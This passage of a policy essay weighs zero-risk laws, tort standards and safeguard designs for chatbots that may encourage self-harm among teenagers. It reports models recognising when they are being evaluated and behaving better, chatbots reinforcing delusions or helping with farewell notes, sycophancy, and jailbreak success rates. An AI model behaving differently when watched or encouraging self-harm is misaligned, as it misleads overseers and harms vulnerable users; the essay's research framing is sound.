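| GPT-5 | 120 prompts written by campaigners | Harmful content | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | Plain harmful requests of many kinds | A clear breach of OpenAI's policies | 4.3% |
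| GPT-5.2 | Persistent attacks of many kinds | A clear breach of OpenAI's policies | 78.5% |

The material matters most. Developers deliberately over-sample hard prompts, because a test that every model passes is useless for improving the next one. OpenAI built its current tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". If a fraction h of real conversations is as hard as those in the test, the overall failure rate is

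r = h × f_hard + (1 − h) × f_easy

where f_hard and f_easy are the failure rates on hard and easy conversations. Take a model that fails in 9 per cent of hard conversations and 0.01 per cent of easy ones. If one conversation in 20 is hard, the overall rate is about 0.46 per cent. If one in 1,000 is hard, it is about 0.019 per cent, some 24 times lower. The test score is 9 per cent in both cases.

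Testing a new model on cases that an old one failed also makes the new one look like a bigger improvement than it is. If two equally good models each fail on a random tenth of all prompts, and a tester gives both models 100 prompts that the old one failed, the old model will score zero and the new one about 90 per cent. This effect probably accounts for some of the rise from 27 to 92 per cent on psychosis and mania. It cannot account for all of it, because real failures are not random and OpenAI had changed GPT-5 a great deal. Similarly, OpenAI says that older models do badly on its fixed set of jailbreaks partly because the attacking software had learned to beat them.

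Graders and policies also change, even within one company. In OpenAI's October 2025 card, the update to GPT-5 Instant raised its self-harm intent score from 87.4 to 93.3 per cent, but in the GPT-5.1 card the same two versions both score 89.3 per cent. OpenAI had called the tests new when it published the October figures, and in later cards it warns against comparing scores across cards because the policies, graders and test data all change. A difference of a few percentage points between two cards is therefore weak evidence that the models behave differently.

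Some tests cover only the model, and others cover the whole system. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures leave out at least some of the safeguards that users would have, which should make the failure rates too high, though the difference may be small. Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models, had special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare their consumer apps with the APIs that most testers use. It found that the models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from banners that point to crisis resources.

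A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with a human score of 0.92.

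Models have become harder to test because they show more signs of knowing when they are being tested. OpenAI's system cards now track how often a model, while reasoning, considers how it will be graded or monitored. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the model before it, and OpenAI names this awareness as a limit on its findings about Astra's behaviour. Those findings mainly concern agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Nobody has measured how much the awareness changes replies to a suicidal user. It might change them very little, since a model trained to respond kindly has no obvious reason to stop when the user is real. But any error would be dangerous, because the model would fail more often in use than in the test.

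Testers can reduce the problem by using real material, as Anthropic did when it asked its models to continue users' conversations. A simulated user who reveals a tidy set of symptoms in ten messages is much easier to spot.

### Results from one large test

The fairest way to measure progress is to give old and new models the same test at the same time, as Transluce did in August 2026. It created 157 simulated users in crisis, many of them difficult edge cases, and made them more lifelike using anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to their chatbots. The simulated users talked to 77 model versions that eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026, producing more than 50,000 conversations with over a million messages. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 kinds of behaviour, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

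The recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed users to human support much more often than earlier models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. The clearest numbers are for delusions and mania, which GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced in 69 to 82 per cent of the simulated conversations. The newest models did so in about 2 to 36 per cent, depending on the model, so a buyer cannot assume that all new models are equally safe.

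This is the best public evidence of improvement, because the users, judges and definitions stayed the same. However, the older models may have behaved differently in the consumer apps that people used in 2024 and 2025. Transluce could reach these models only through the API, because their developers had already withdrawn them from the apps. The developers' cooperation could also raise doubts about independence, but Transluce published the transcripts, the judges' scores and a template of the agreements it signed, so other researchers can check the work.

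The remaining failures tend to occur when a model treats a user's situation as a practical task. Recent models often helped with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested the story was about the user, and a few helped write farewell notes. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said in Axios' *Study* (2026). Under the working definition of encouragement, such help is a failure if the user has shown signs of risk. Transluce classifies the creative writing as a grey area and the notes as practical support for preparing to die, so its finding of almost no facilitation depends partly on how it defines its categories.

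### Results of zero

Few published tests report zero failures. The RAND study found no direct answers to the questions in the highest risk group, with 300 replies to each question across the three chatbots. That result is solid, but it covers a small number of questions, all of them explicit and sent without any earlier conversation. None of the self-harm scores in OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is perfect.

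Those cards contain perfect scores for other kinds of harm, such as the release of personal data, but some may rest on very few trials. The personal data scores are 93.1, 96.6 and 100 per cent, which match two, one and no failures in a set of 29 examples. GPT-6 Astra also recorded zero violations in tests of whether it would break rules while working as an agent, but OpenAI cautions that a zero in one such test "does not establish" that the model would respect every limit in real use.

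Among findings of zero failures, the one closest to ordinary use comes from an audit of 20,000 real conversations with an AI mental-health service. A language model flagged roughly 800 conversations that might involve risk, and clinicians reviewed them. They found no case in which a user at risk of suicide had failed to receive crisis resources, but they found three mentions of self-injury without suicidal intent that had not triggered a crisis response. That is 0.015 per cent of all the conversations, or 0.38 per cent of the flagged ones. The same service had failed far more often on sets of test prompts. The true number of missed cases could be higher than three, because clinicians did not check unflagged conversations for risk. The audit also counted only missing crisis responses, not replies that encouraged self-harm.

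## What happens when a law demands zero risk

No court interpreted AB 1064's incapability standard, because the governor vetoed the bill. But judges have interpreted older laws that were just as absolute, including a federal ban on food additives that cause cancer and a California gun rule that manufacturers called impossible to follow. In contrast, when Congress and its safety regulators set rules for medicine bottles and cigarette lighters to protect children under five from poison and fire, they openly accepted that some children would get past the safeguards.

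### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress passed a law requiring food additives to be safe. Under its Delaney Clause, named after the congressman who proposed it, an additive could not count as safe if it was found to cause cancer in people or animals. Delaney was reacting partly to a decision by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to allow small residues of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. He told a hearing that the decision had opened a door to carcinogens and that the door "should be slammed shut and locked", a remark quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992). Scientists had testified that nobody could determine a safe dose of a carcinogen. Congress passed a nearly identical clause for colour additives in 1960.

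The FDA tried to soften the rule for colours in 1986, when it approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for use in cosmetics. Both caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a panel of government scientists estimated the lifetime risk to a user at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had used both dyes, the red would have caused at most about 27 cancers over their lifetimes, and the orange probably none. The FDA relied on the *de minimis* doctrine, the principle that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

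Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the judges accepted that the risks were trivial. They compared the risks with that of eating one peanut every 250 days. If the peanuts contain as much mould toxin as the FDA permits, the lifetime cancer risk is one in a million, nine times the risk from the red dye. The judges nevertheless ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance".

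The judges relied mainly on the law's wording. Congress had told the FDA to weigh factors such as probable exposure for other hazards, but it had barred the agency from approving any dye it found to induce cancer. A House committee had also heard and rejected proposals to allow tiny amounts. Courts usually presume that an agency may disregard trivial risks unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", and the judges concluded that it had been in this case. The FDA then argued that a dye that posed a negligible risk to humans did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, but the judges rejected this as the same argument in another form.

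They also saw that the rule could make people less safe. A cosmetics company that could not use a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of one in 20 million might switch to a dye that was toxic in some other way, with a risk of one in 10 million. The second dye would be lawful because the absolute rule applied only to cancer. The D.C. Circuit found no sign that anyone had pointed this out to Congress, but it understood why legislators might have wanted an absolute rule. The public was deeply afraid of cancer, several members thought that colours had no value beyond appearance, and Congress could change the law if it turned out to be a mistake.

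Five years later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost a similar case over four pesticides. It had found that they caused cancer but let them remain in processed foods because it considered the risk negligible. The EPA generally used that word for an added lifetime risk of one in a million or less, according to GAO, the auditing agency of Congress. The EPA cited a National Academy of Sciences study, which found that the clause could ban one pesticide while a more dangerous one stayed on the market, because the clause applied to residues that became more concentrated during processing. Whether a residue did so had little to do with its risk of causing cancer. The Ninth Circuit replied that improving the system was a job for Congress.

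In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required a "reasonable certainty" that they would do no harm. The FDA had long used that phrase for additives in general, and *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (*Regulation*, 1985) noted that it "has never been taken to mean zero risk". The absolute rule remained for other food additives and for colours.

The FDA withdrew approval of Red No. 3, a dye that makes sweets and icing cherry-red, even though it found that the dye met the standard of reasonable certainty of no harm (Federal Register, 2025). Studies had found thyroid tumours in male rats that ate large amounts of the dye, and the Delaney Clause therefore required the agency to withdraw approval. The FDA (2025) explained that these tumours arise through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, and that the available evidence did not support claims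 that the dye put people at risk. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using it.

The FDA accepted in 1990 that Red No. 3 caused cancer in rats, and it ended the dye's use in cosmetics that year. Although the rule allowed no exceptions, the agency left the dye in food for another 35 years, until campaigners petitioned for its removal.

### How far the comparison with additives goes

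The additive cases suggest that an operator could not have escaped AB 1064 just by showing that its chatbot rarely failed. When legislators write an absolute rule without a tolerated level of risk, judges are reluctant to add one. California's courts would not have had to follow these federal decisions, and the word "foreseeably" in AB 1064 gave judges more discretion than anything in the Delaney Clause. The dye makers had risk estimates of one in millions or billions, and no operator of a general chatbot has shown a risk close to that low.

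In one respect, AB 1064 was stricter than the Delaney Clause, which applies only after an appropriate test has found that a substance causes cancer. An additive that passes its tests can stay on the market even though nobody has proved that it could never cause cancer. Under a literal reading of AB 1064, passing tests would not have been enough for a chatbot to comply.

Both kinds of rule become harder to satisfy as testing improves. In the dye case, the cosmetics industry told the court that scientists knew of only four human carcinogens in 1958 but 37 by 1978, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. Chemists were testing more thoroughly, and each discovery could trigger a ban. Better red-teaming would have had the same effect on chatbots, since a tester who runs a thousand conversations will almost certainly miss a failure that appears once in a million.

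Congress partly solved this problem for drugs and feed given to farm animals. The law allows carcinogens for this use if approved tests detect no residue of them in the food that people eat. "No residue" therefore means none that a specified test can detect, which a manufacturer can demonstrate. Legislators could likewise require that a chatbot have no failures in a specified test, but the rule's strictness would then depend on the test's size and quality.

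The comparison does not hold for substitutes. If the FDA bans one dye, a confectioner can use another. After the pesticide ruling, a spokesman for the California Farm Bureau told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that farmers could probably find other chemicals or methods, though they were nervous about further bans. An operator cannot replace its language model with one that is incapable of failure, because every general model has the same weakness. Some legislators dismissed food colours as mere decoration. Legislators might say the same of a chatbot that only pretends to be a child's girlfriend, but they could not say it of one that children use to learn algebra or practise a language.

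### A requirement that nobody could meet

California's highest court has considered what happens when a company says that it cannot do what the law requires. In 2007 the legislature required new models of semiautomatic pistol to use a technique called microstamping. Microscopic characters in at least two places inside the gun would stamp its make, model and serial number onto each cartridge case when the gun fired, so that police could trace a case found at a crime scene. The rule took effect in 2013, after the state's Department of Justice certified that patents did not restrict the technology, but not that the technology worked.

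The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, sued, relying on a sentence that has been in California's Civil Code since 1872: "The law never requires impossibilities." An appeal court agreed that judges could strike down the microstamping rule if the industry proved that compliance was impossible. All seven judges of the California Supreme Court rejected that view in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018).

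The majority assumed, for the sake of argument, that no manufacturer could comply with the microstamping law. It still held that the maxim "the law never requires impossibilities" only guides how courts interpret statutes and gives them no power to cancel one. Impossibility can "occasionally excuse noncompliance", but only if the legislature would have wanted such an exception. The court's examples include people who filed lawsuits late because they could not have filed in time, and an irrigation district excused in 1931 from a duty to build drains because the cost would have ruined it. The majority found nothing in the wording or purpose of the microstamping law to support an excuse once the rule was in force.

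Justice Ming Chin agreed that the rule should stand but objected to that last step, arguing that a court should remain free to excuse a manufacturer in a particular case that the legislature had not foreseen. He pointed out that the majority relied on a certificate that concerned only patents. The majority stated that the law did not let courts "independently carve out exceptions for impossibility". Reason, a libertarian magazine, overlooked this statement when it wrote that the court had not suggested that people could face punishment for failing to do the impossible.

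An operator facing an incapability standard in California therefore could not have the law struck down by proving that no language model can meet it, even if the judge accepted every theorem about the limits of alignment and filters. The operator could still bring a constitutional challenge, for example on free speech grounds, because the California Supreme Court expressly left such challenges open.

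The operator would also struggle to have its breach excused. The irrigation district could not avoid its duty, whereas AB 1064 set a condition for giving children access to a companion chatbot. An operator that could not meet the condition could obey the law by keeping children out, just as a gun manufacturer could obey by selling no new pistols in California. A chatbot that only chooses from a list of carefully approved replies could also meet the condition, so meeting it was not strictly impossible.

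The argument that compliance is impossible is more useful to operators when it concerns how to interpret the law's wording. The court compared it to the principle that judges should avoid interpretations with absurd results. If a literal reading of "not foreseeably capable" would exclude every general chatbot, a judge has a reason to prefer a narrower reading that careful operators could comply with. The state could answer that the bill was meant to exclude those chatbots, so the result would not be absurd.

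The microstamping law is also easier to defend than an incapability standard, because a manufacturer that solves the engineering problem can prove it by firing the pistol and reading the marks under a microscope. An operator would have no comparable way to prove that a general chatbot was incapable of encouraging self-harm, even if it somehow built one.

### Bottles and lighters

Congress avoided requiring perfection in the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970. The Act defines child-resistant packaging, which it calls "special packaging", as packaging that is "significantly difficult for children under 5 years of age to open" within a reasonable time but not difficult for normal adults. The definition, which the Code of Federal Regulations repeats in *Poison Prevention Packaging*, ends with the qualification that the term "does not mean packaging which all such children cannot open". Packaging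 World, a trade magazine, therefore advises companies not to call such packaging child-proof.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that sets the standard, defined "significantly difficult" numerically. At least 85 per cent of the children in a test must fail to open the package within five minutes. A tester then shows the children who failed how to open it, and they may use their teeth. After another five minutes, at least 80 per cent of all the children must still have failed. For tablets in individual blisters, only the 80 per cent threshold applies.

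The children are 42 to 51 months old and sit in pairs in a familiar place, such as their nursery school. Testers begin with 50 children. If the result is unclear, they add groups of 50, up to 200 children in all. To avoid a skewed result, no more than 20 per cent of each group may come from one site, and no tester may handle more than 30 per cent of the group. The test for disposable and novelty cigarette lighters is similar.

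| | Most packaging | Cigarette lighters |
|---|---|---|
| Children in each group | 50 | 100 |
| Maximum number of children | 200 | 200 |
| Passes after the first group | At most 3 openings in 5 minutes and 5 in 10 minutes | At most 10 successful operations |
| Fails after the first group | 11 or more in 5 minutes, or 15 or more in 10 minutes | 19 or more |
| Highest passing result with 200 children | 30 in 5 minutes and 40 in 10 minutes | 30 |

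The CPSC adopted the lighter standard in 1993. Fires started by children playing with lighters had killed an estimated 160 people a year between 1988 and 1990, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Findings* (2012). Because giving a four-year-old a working lighter would be dangerous, children in the tests receive a surrogate, a copy without fuel that makes a sound or shows a signal when operated correctly. Manufacturers must check that the lighters they sell are as child-resistant as the surrogates. They must also keep the test records and produce them within 48 hours if CPSC officials ask.

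The packaging standard also requires that at least 90 per cent of a panel of older adults be able to use the package properly. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced a panel of younger adults with one of 100 people aged 50 to 70. A bottle that nobody could open would fail the adult test, although it would pass the children's one. AB 1064 had no equivalent, but a chatbot standard modelled on packaging would limit over-refusal as well as harmful replies.

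For blister packs, the test counts a failure when a child reaches the number of tablets that could seriously harm a 25-pound child, or more than eight, whichever is lower. Opening one blister is therefore not necessarily a failure. The CPSC tied the definition to the injury it wanted to prevent. Chatbot testers also have to base their definition of encouragement on the harm a reply could cause, but they have no toxicology to guide them.

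Those percentages would be indefensible for chatbots. A child who opens a medicine bottle still has to swallow the contents, and a careful parent will have put the bottle on a high shelf. But when a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager to self-harm, the harmful event has already happened. In a given week, 1.2 million ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts or plans. If 15 per cent of them received a harmful reply, that would be 180,000 people.

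A ten-minute test of a child-resistant bottle roughly matches a toddler's patience, but a teenager may talk to a companion chatbot for months. Chatbots also face new attacks each week, because teenagers share ways around their safeguards online, and one successful jailbreak may work for thousands of users the next day. Young children can't spread a trick for opening a cap in this way, so a bottle's test result still applies years later, while a chatbot's may be out of date within a month.

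The chatbot itself also changes. *Requirements for cigarette lighters* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, counts lighters as one model only if they do not differ "in any manner that may affect child-resistance". If legislators applied that definition to chatbots, any new language model, rewritten system instruction or different classifier threshold would create a new product that needed a new test.

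The last difference is that lighter testers use real children and a harmless copy of the product, while chatbot testers use the real product and simulated teenagers. No responsible researcher would let a hundred suicidal teenagers talk to a chatbot to find out how many it harms. The results are therefore reliable only to the extent that the simulated teenagers respond as real ones would.

### Whether absolute rules are worth their costs

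One serious defence of absolute rules is that the officials who enforce them do not have to win an argument about probabilities against a company with more money and better data. Under the Delaney Clause, scientists were free to judge whether a substance caused cancer, but once they decided that it did, no lobbyist could persuade them to allow it because its benefits outweighed the risk. Parents may also find it repugnant for a legislator to write down how many children a product is allowed to harm. In 1960 Arthur Flemming, the health secretary who defended the clause before Congress, asked about carcinogens in food, "why should we take that risk?"

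Legislators cannot remove a risk by declining to put a number on it. A dye that replaces a banned one has its own risk, and so does whatever a lonely 15-year-old does after losing access to a supervised chatbot. Some teenagers will talk to friends instead, while others will claim to be adults or find a service with weaker safeguards. Nobody knows how many will do each, so it is hard to say whether a ban would save lives or lead to more deaths.

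Supporters of strict rules also argue that such rules force companies to improve their technology. If legislators demand only what companies can already do, companies have little reason to invest in doing better. Companies also know more about their technology than legislators do, so they can call a requirement impossible when it is merely expensive. Legal Planet's *Environmental Law Professors File Amicus Brief in Defense of Technology-Forcing* (2017) describes how thirteen environmental law professors defended such laws before the California Supreme Court in the microstamping case. If a court could cancel a requirement because nobody had met it yet, an industry could defeat the law by not trying. Legal Planet's *California Supreme Court Rejects Ploy to Limit the Legislature’s Authority* (2018) calls the decision a victory for laws of this kind.

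Microstamping offers little support for the theory. Eleven years after the legislature passed the requirement, the industry's lawyer, Larry Keane, told the Star Tribune that it was still "literally impossible to comply". Smith & Wesson had announced in 2014 that it would withdraw some guns from California, and after the ruling Keane said that no new semiautomatic models would go on sale there for the time being, Government Technology reported. Manufacturers could still sell the older models on the state's approved list, which weakened the pressure to invent anything. The case shows that companies can respond to a demanding rule by leaving the market, though it does not prove that technology-forcing fails in general.

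Withdrawing a chatbot from minors is not always a bad outcome. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats though no incapability standard required it to, and many of AB 1064's supporters would have welcomed the same step from other companion services until they were safer. But withdrawal is a loss when the same rule also removes a chatbot that helps a child with homework or directs a distressed child to a hotline.

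The packaging and lighter rules give companies more useful incentives. The CPSC must find that special packaging for a substance is technically feasible before requiring it. It may not prescribe a particular design, so manufacturers can compete to find the cheapest one that passes. But a company has no legal reason to improve a package that already passes. Legislators could correct this for chatbots by lowering the permitted failure rate as the best systems improve. They could not use an incapability standard to encourage gradual improvement, because engineers who cut a failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million would be no closer to compliance.

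Selective enforcement is perhaps the greatest danger of a zero-risk law for chatbots. Officials tend to avoid applying an absolute rule when they think the result is foolish. The FDA and the EPA both invented exceptions to the Delaney Clause, and Red No. 3 stayed in food for decades. After the EPA lost its case, its own policy required it to cancel the related approvals for raw food, but it had not yet done so when GAO reported in 1994. Under a literal incapability standard, nearly every operator that admitted children to a general companion chatbot would be breaking the law from the first day. The attorney general could not sue them all, and might choose a company because its chatbot was unusually dangerous, or because the company was rich, unpopular or in the news. The company's safety record would give it no legal protection.

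## Tort law's test of reasonable safety and alternative design

A company's safety record matters much more in a tort suit, in which an injured person or a bereaved family seeks compensation. Under most tort tests, jurors decide whether the company could reasonably have made its product safer and whether the change would have prevented the injury. A chatbot that occasionally encourages self-harm can pass such a test, and one that does so less often can still fail if its maker left out a cheap and effective safeguard.

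### Negligence and defective design

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee in charge of it was ashore. He reasoned that the owner was at fault if

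B < PL

where B is the burden of a precaution (keeping someone on board), P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution makes an accident less likely without ruling it out, P becomes the reduction in probability. Suppose a filter would cut the yearly chance of a $10 million injury from 50 to 20 per cent. Its expected benefit is $3 million a year. On this formula, an operator that refuses to spend $1 million a year on the filter is negligent, and one that refuses to spend $5 million is not, although in both cases the injury may still happen.

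Jurors seldom see the formula. Under California's standard instructions, they decide what a reasonably careful company would have done in the same situation, so they can give a child's life more weight than an economist would.

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, however careful its maker was. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the American rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many courts follow although it does not bind them. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if "a reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and if leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". The plaintiff has to prove both points. An expert can usually describe the alternative without building it, but it has to be feasible. A general chatbot with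 a second classifier for long conversations might qualify as an alternative, but one that never encourages self-harm would not, because nobody knows how to make it.

California's courts, where most of the private suits against OpenAI are pending, use different tests. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. One is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The other is to show that the design caused the injury, after which the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users.

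The same court limited the consumer expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). Terri Soule injured her ankles when a collision drove a wheel of her Camaro into the floor. The court decided that ordinary drivers have no clear idea how a car's frame should behave in such a crash. Jurors may rely on consumer expectations only if everyday experience lets them judge the product's minimum safety without expert opinion on the merits of its design. In more technical cases, they have to weigh the design's risks and benefits.

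A court could apply either the consumer expectations test or the risk-benefit test to a chatbot. If a homework assistant tells a 14-year-old that suicide is a noble choice, jurors hardly need expert testimony to decide that it is less safe than parents expect. But jurors have no everyday experience to help them judge a complaint that a classifier missed a hint in the 300th message, so a judge would probably direct them to weigh risks and benefits. The consumer expectations test does not require the plaintiff to propose a better design, but it sets only a minimum level of safety and does not require that the product never fail.

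The burden of proof matters a great deal here because nobody has measured how many injuries a session limit would prevent among suicidal teenagers. Under the Restatement, the lack of data hurts the family, which has to prove that the alternative would have made the product safer. California's second test instead requires the company to prove that its design was worth the risk, so the lack of data hurts the company.

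### Foreseeable misuse and broken specifications

OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT by getting around its warnings. Manufacturers can be liable even when a customer uses a product in a way they forbade. For example, courts have long expected car makers to design for crashes, which are unintended but predictable. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise, jurors can find the user partly at fault and reduce the damages. They judge a child's fault by what a reasonable child of the same age would have done.

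The simple workarounds that teenagers share are predictable misuse, because researchers and campaigners have published many of them and developers test for them. Plans that a user keeps hidden are harder to predict. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is weaker when a user has repeatedly told the chatbot that they want to die.

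A lawyer could make the bolder argument that a harmful reply is a manufacturing defect, like a flaw in the glass that makes a lemonade bottle explode. The maker is liable for a bottle that departs from its design, even if the design is excellent and the maker took all possible care. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, rules out encouraging self-harm, so the lawyer could argue that a reply encouraging it departs from the specification in the same way. It helps this argument that the court in *Barker* described a manufacturing defect as a departure from "the manufacturer's intended result".

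The better argument against treating a bad reply as a manufacturing defect is that the *Model Spec* sets goals for training, whereas a blueprint describes an object that the factory already knows how to make. A weaker argument is that the reply is a product of the design, because every user gets the same software, the random choice of words is part of that design, and the developer knew that some replies would break the specification. But a bottler also knows that a few bottles in every million will be flawed, and that knowledge doesn't excuse it from liability. Judges may also worry that holding developers liable for departures from their specifications would encourage them to write vaguer ones.

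If a court accepted the argument, a company would be liable for a single bad reply no matter how careful it had been. Tort law would then be close to an output prohibition. But a family would still have to prove that the reply caused an injury, and a chatbot would not be defective merely because it could give such a reply.

### What particular safeguards achieve

Plaintiffs and their experts can propose several alternative designs. The evidence for these designs is uneven, and much of it comes from related fields.

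The best figures on filters come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which tested filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, among other things. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They raised the share of ordinary requests that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power it used by 23.7 per cent. Anthropic has since reported a version that needs much less computing power and refuses only 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests. A filter for self-harm would probably perform worse, since encouragement can be a matter of tone and context. But the study makes it hard for a company to argue that output filters are impractical at scale.

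The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. If this is correct, the alternative design that matters in their case is a better response to the flags, because detecting danger is useless if nothing is done about it.

A crisis referral, the most common response, works for only some people. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran a randomized trial on Koko, a mental-health app whose software detected posts by users in crisis. Only 21.8 per cent of these users said they were very likely to use the referrals they received. Many said that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. Some users then received a short automated exchange that addressed such obstacles. Among users who answered a survey a few hours later, those who had received the exchange reported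 using crisis services 23 per cent more than those who had not. Fewer than half answered the survey, and the trial did not measure suicide attempts, but it suggests that a chatbot can do better than display a phone number, at almost no extra cost.

Ending the conversation prevents a harmful next reply, but it may leave a suicidal person alone. Developers disagree about this approach. When Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations in 2025, it instructed them not to do so if the user might be at imminent risk of self-harm. In the Koko trial, wanting to keep chatting was one of the main reasons for not calling a hotline, so a chatbot that ends the conversation may cut off the people who don't act on a referral.

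Handing the conversation to a trained person avoids this problem but adds staffing costs. If each of the 1.2 million people who express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in a week talked to a counsellor for 20 minutes, OpenAI would need 10,000 counsellors doing nothing else for 40 hours a week. It could reduce that number by reserving them for the most urgent cases. A false promise of a handover is much easier to fix, because an operator can stop its chatbot from making one at little cost and with no loss to any user. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT failed to disengage and told him a human would take over when none did.

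Session limits address the long conversations in which safeguards often work poorly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked more. A limit would affect most teenagers very little, since they spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). But a small group may still talk for hours, and a fixed limit may cut one of them off in the middle of a crisis.

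Switching memory off by default can reduce a model's excessive agreement with users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain et al., 2025) tested models with two weeks of context from 38 real users and found that stored user profiles produced the largest increases in such agreement, with a 45 per cent increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But without memory, a model also loses warning signs from earlier conversations. An operator could keep only short records of risk, like OpenAI's safety summaries, but the effect of doing so on self-harm is unknown.

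Parental alerts reach only families that have set them up. In 2024 Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a Senate committee that roughly 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and that parents supervised about 400,000 teenage accounts, or about 2 per cent. An operator could raise this share by requiring minors to link their accounts to a parent's, but this would exclude children whose parents refuse or are absent.

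Alerts can also be wrong. The Associated Press (2025) examined more than 1,200 incidents that the monitoring software Gaggle flagged to a school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. A false alarm at school usually leads to an awkward conversation, but an alert to a violent parent could put a child in danger. The system also needs another person to contact when a parent is the reason for the child's despair.

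Any of these designs can hurt people whom the chatbot was helping. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 reported that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who used general chatbots for emotional support, some of whom felt rejected when a safety message interrupted them at a vulnerable moment. After Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, De Freitas and colleagues found that users mourned the companion they had known. These studies rely on users' own accounts, and people who died or gave up on the product could not take part. They don't prove that chatbots prevent suicide overall, but they are good reason to count the harm of cutting people off when comparing designs.

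### A worked comparison

A hypothetical example shows how a jury might compare designs. An operator has a million teenage users, 20,000 of whom talk to its chatbot about suicide or self-harm in a year. Under the present design, 200 of them receive a reply that encourages self-harm. One in 100 of these replies causes a serious injury or death. One in 10,000 at-risk users who lose access to such conversations is seriously harmed as a result. All these numbers are assumptions, and the last is the most speculative.

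The operator considers three changes. The first is a classifier that triggers a supportive reply and help reaching a hotline. It prevents 60 per cent of failures, but 1,000 at-risk users dislike the new replies and leave. The second is a classifier that ends every flagged conversation, which prevents 80 per cent of failures and cuts off 18,000 at-risk users. The third is a daily time limit, which prevents 25 per cent of failures and cuts off 2,000. The yearly costs include the inconvenience of interrupting harmless conversations.

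| Design | Users who receive a failure | Injuries from failures | Injuries from being cut off | Total injuries | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present design | 200 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | None |
| Classifier with supportive reply | 80 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | $3 million |
| Classifier that ends conversations | 40 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | $3 million |
| Daily time limit | 150 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | $1 million |

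The supportive classifier costs $3 million and prevents 1.1 serious injuries, which are worth $11 million if jurors value each at $10 million. At that value, an operator that left the classifier out would be negligent under Hand's formula, and a plaintiff could present it as a reasonable alternative design. The design that ends conversations has the fewest failures, but it causes more injuries than it prevents.

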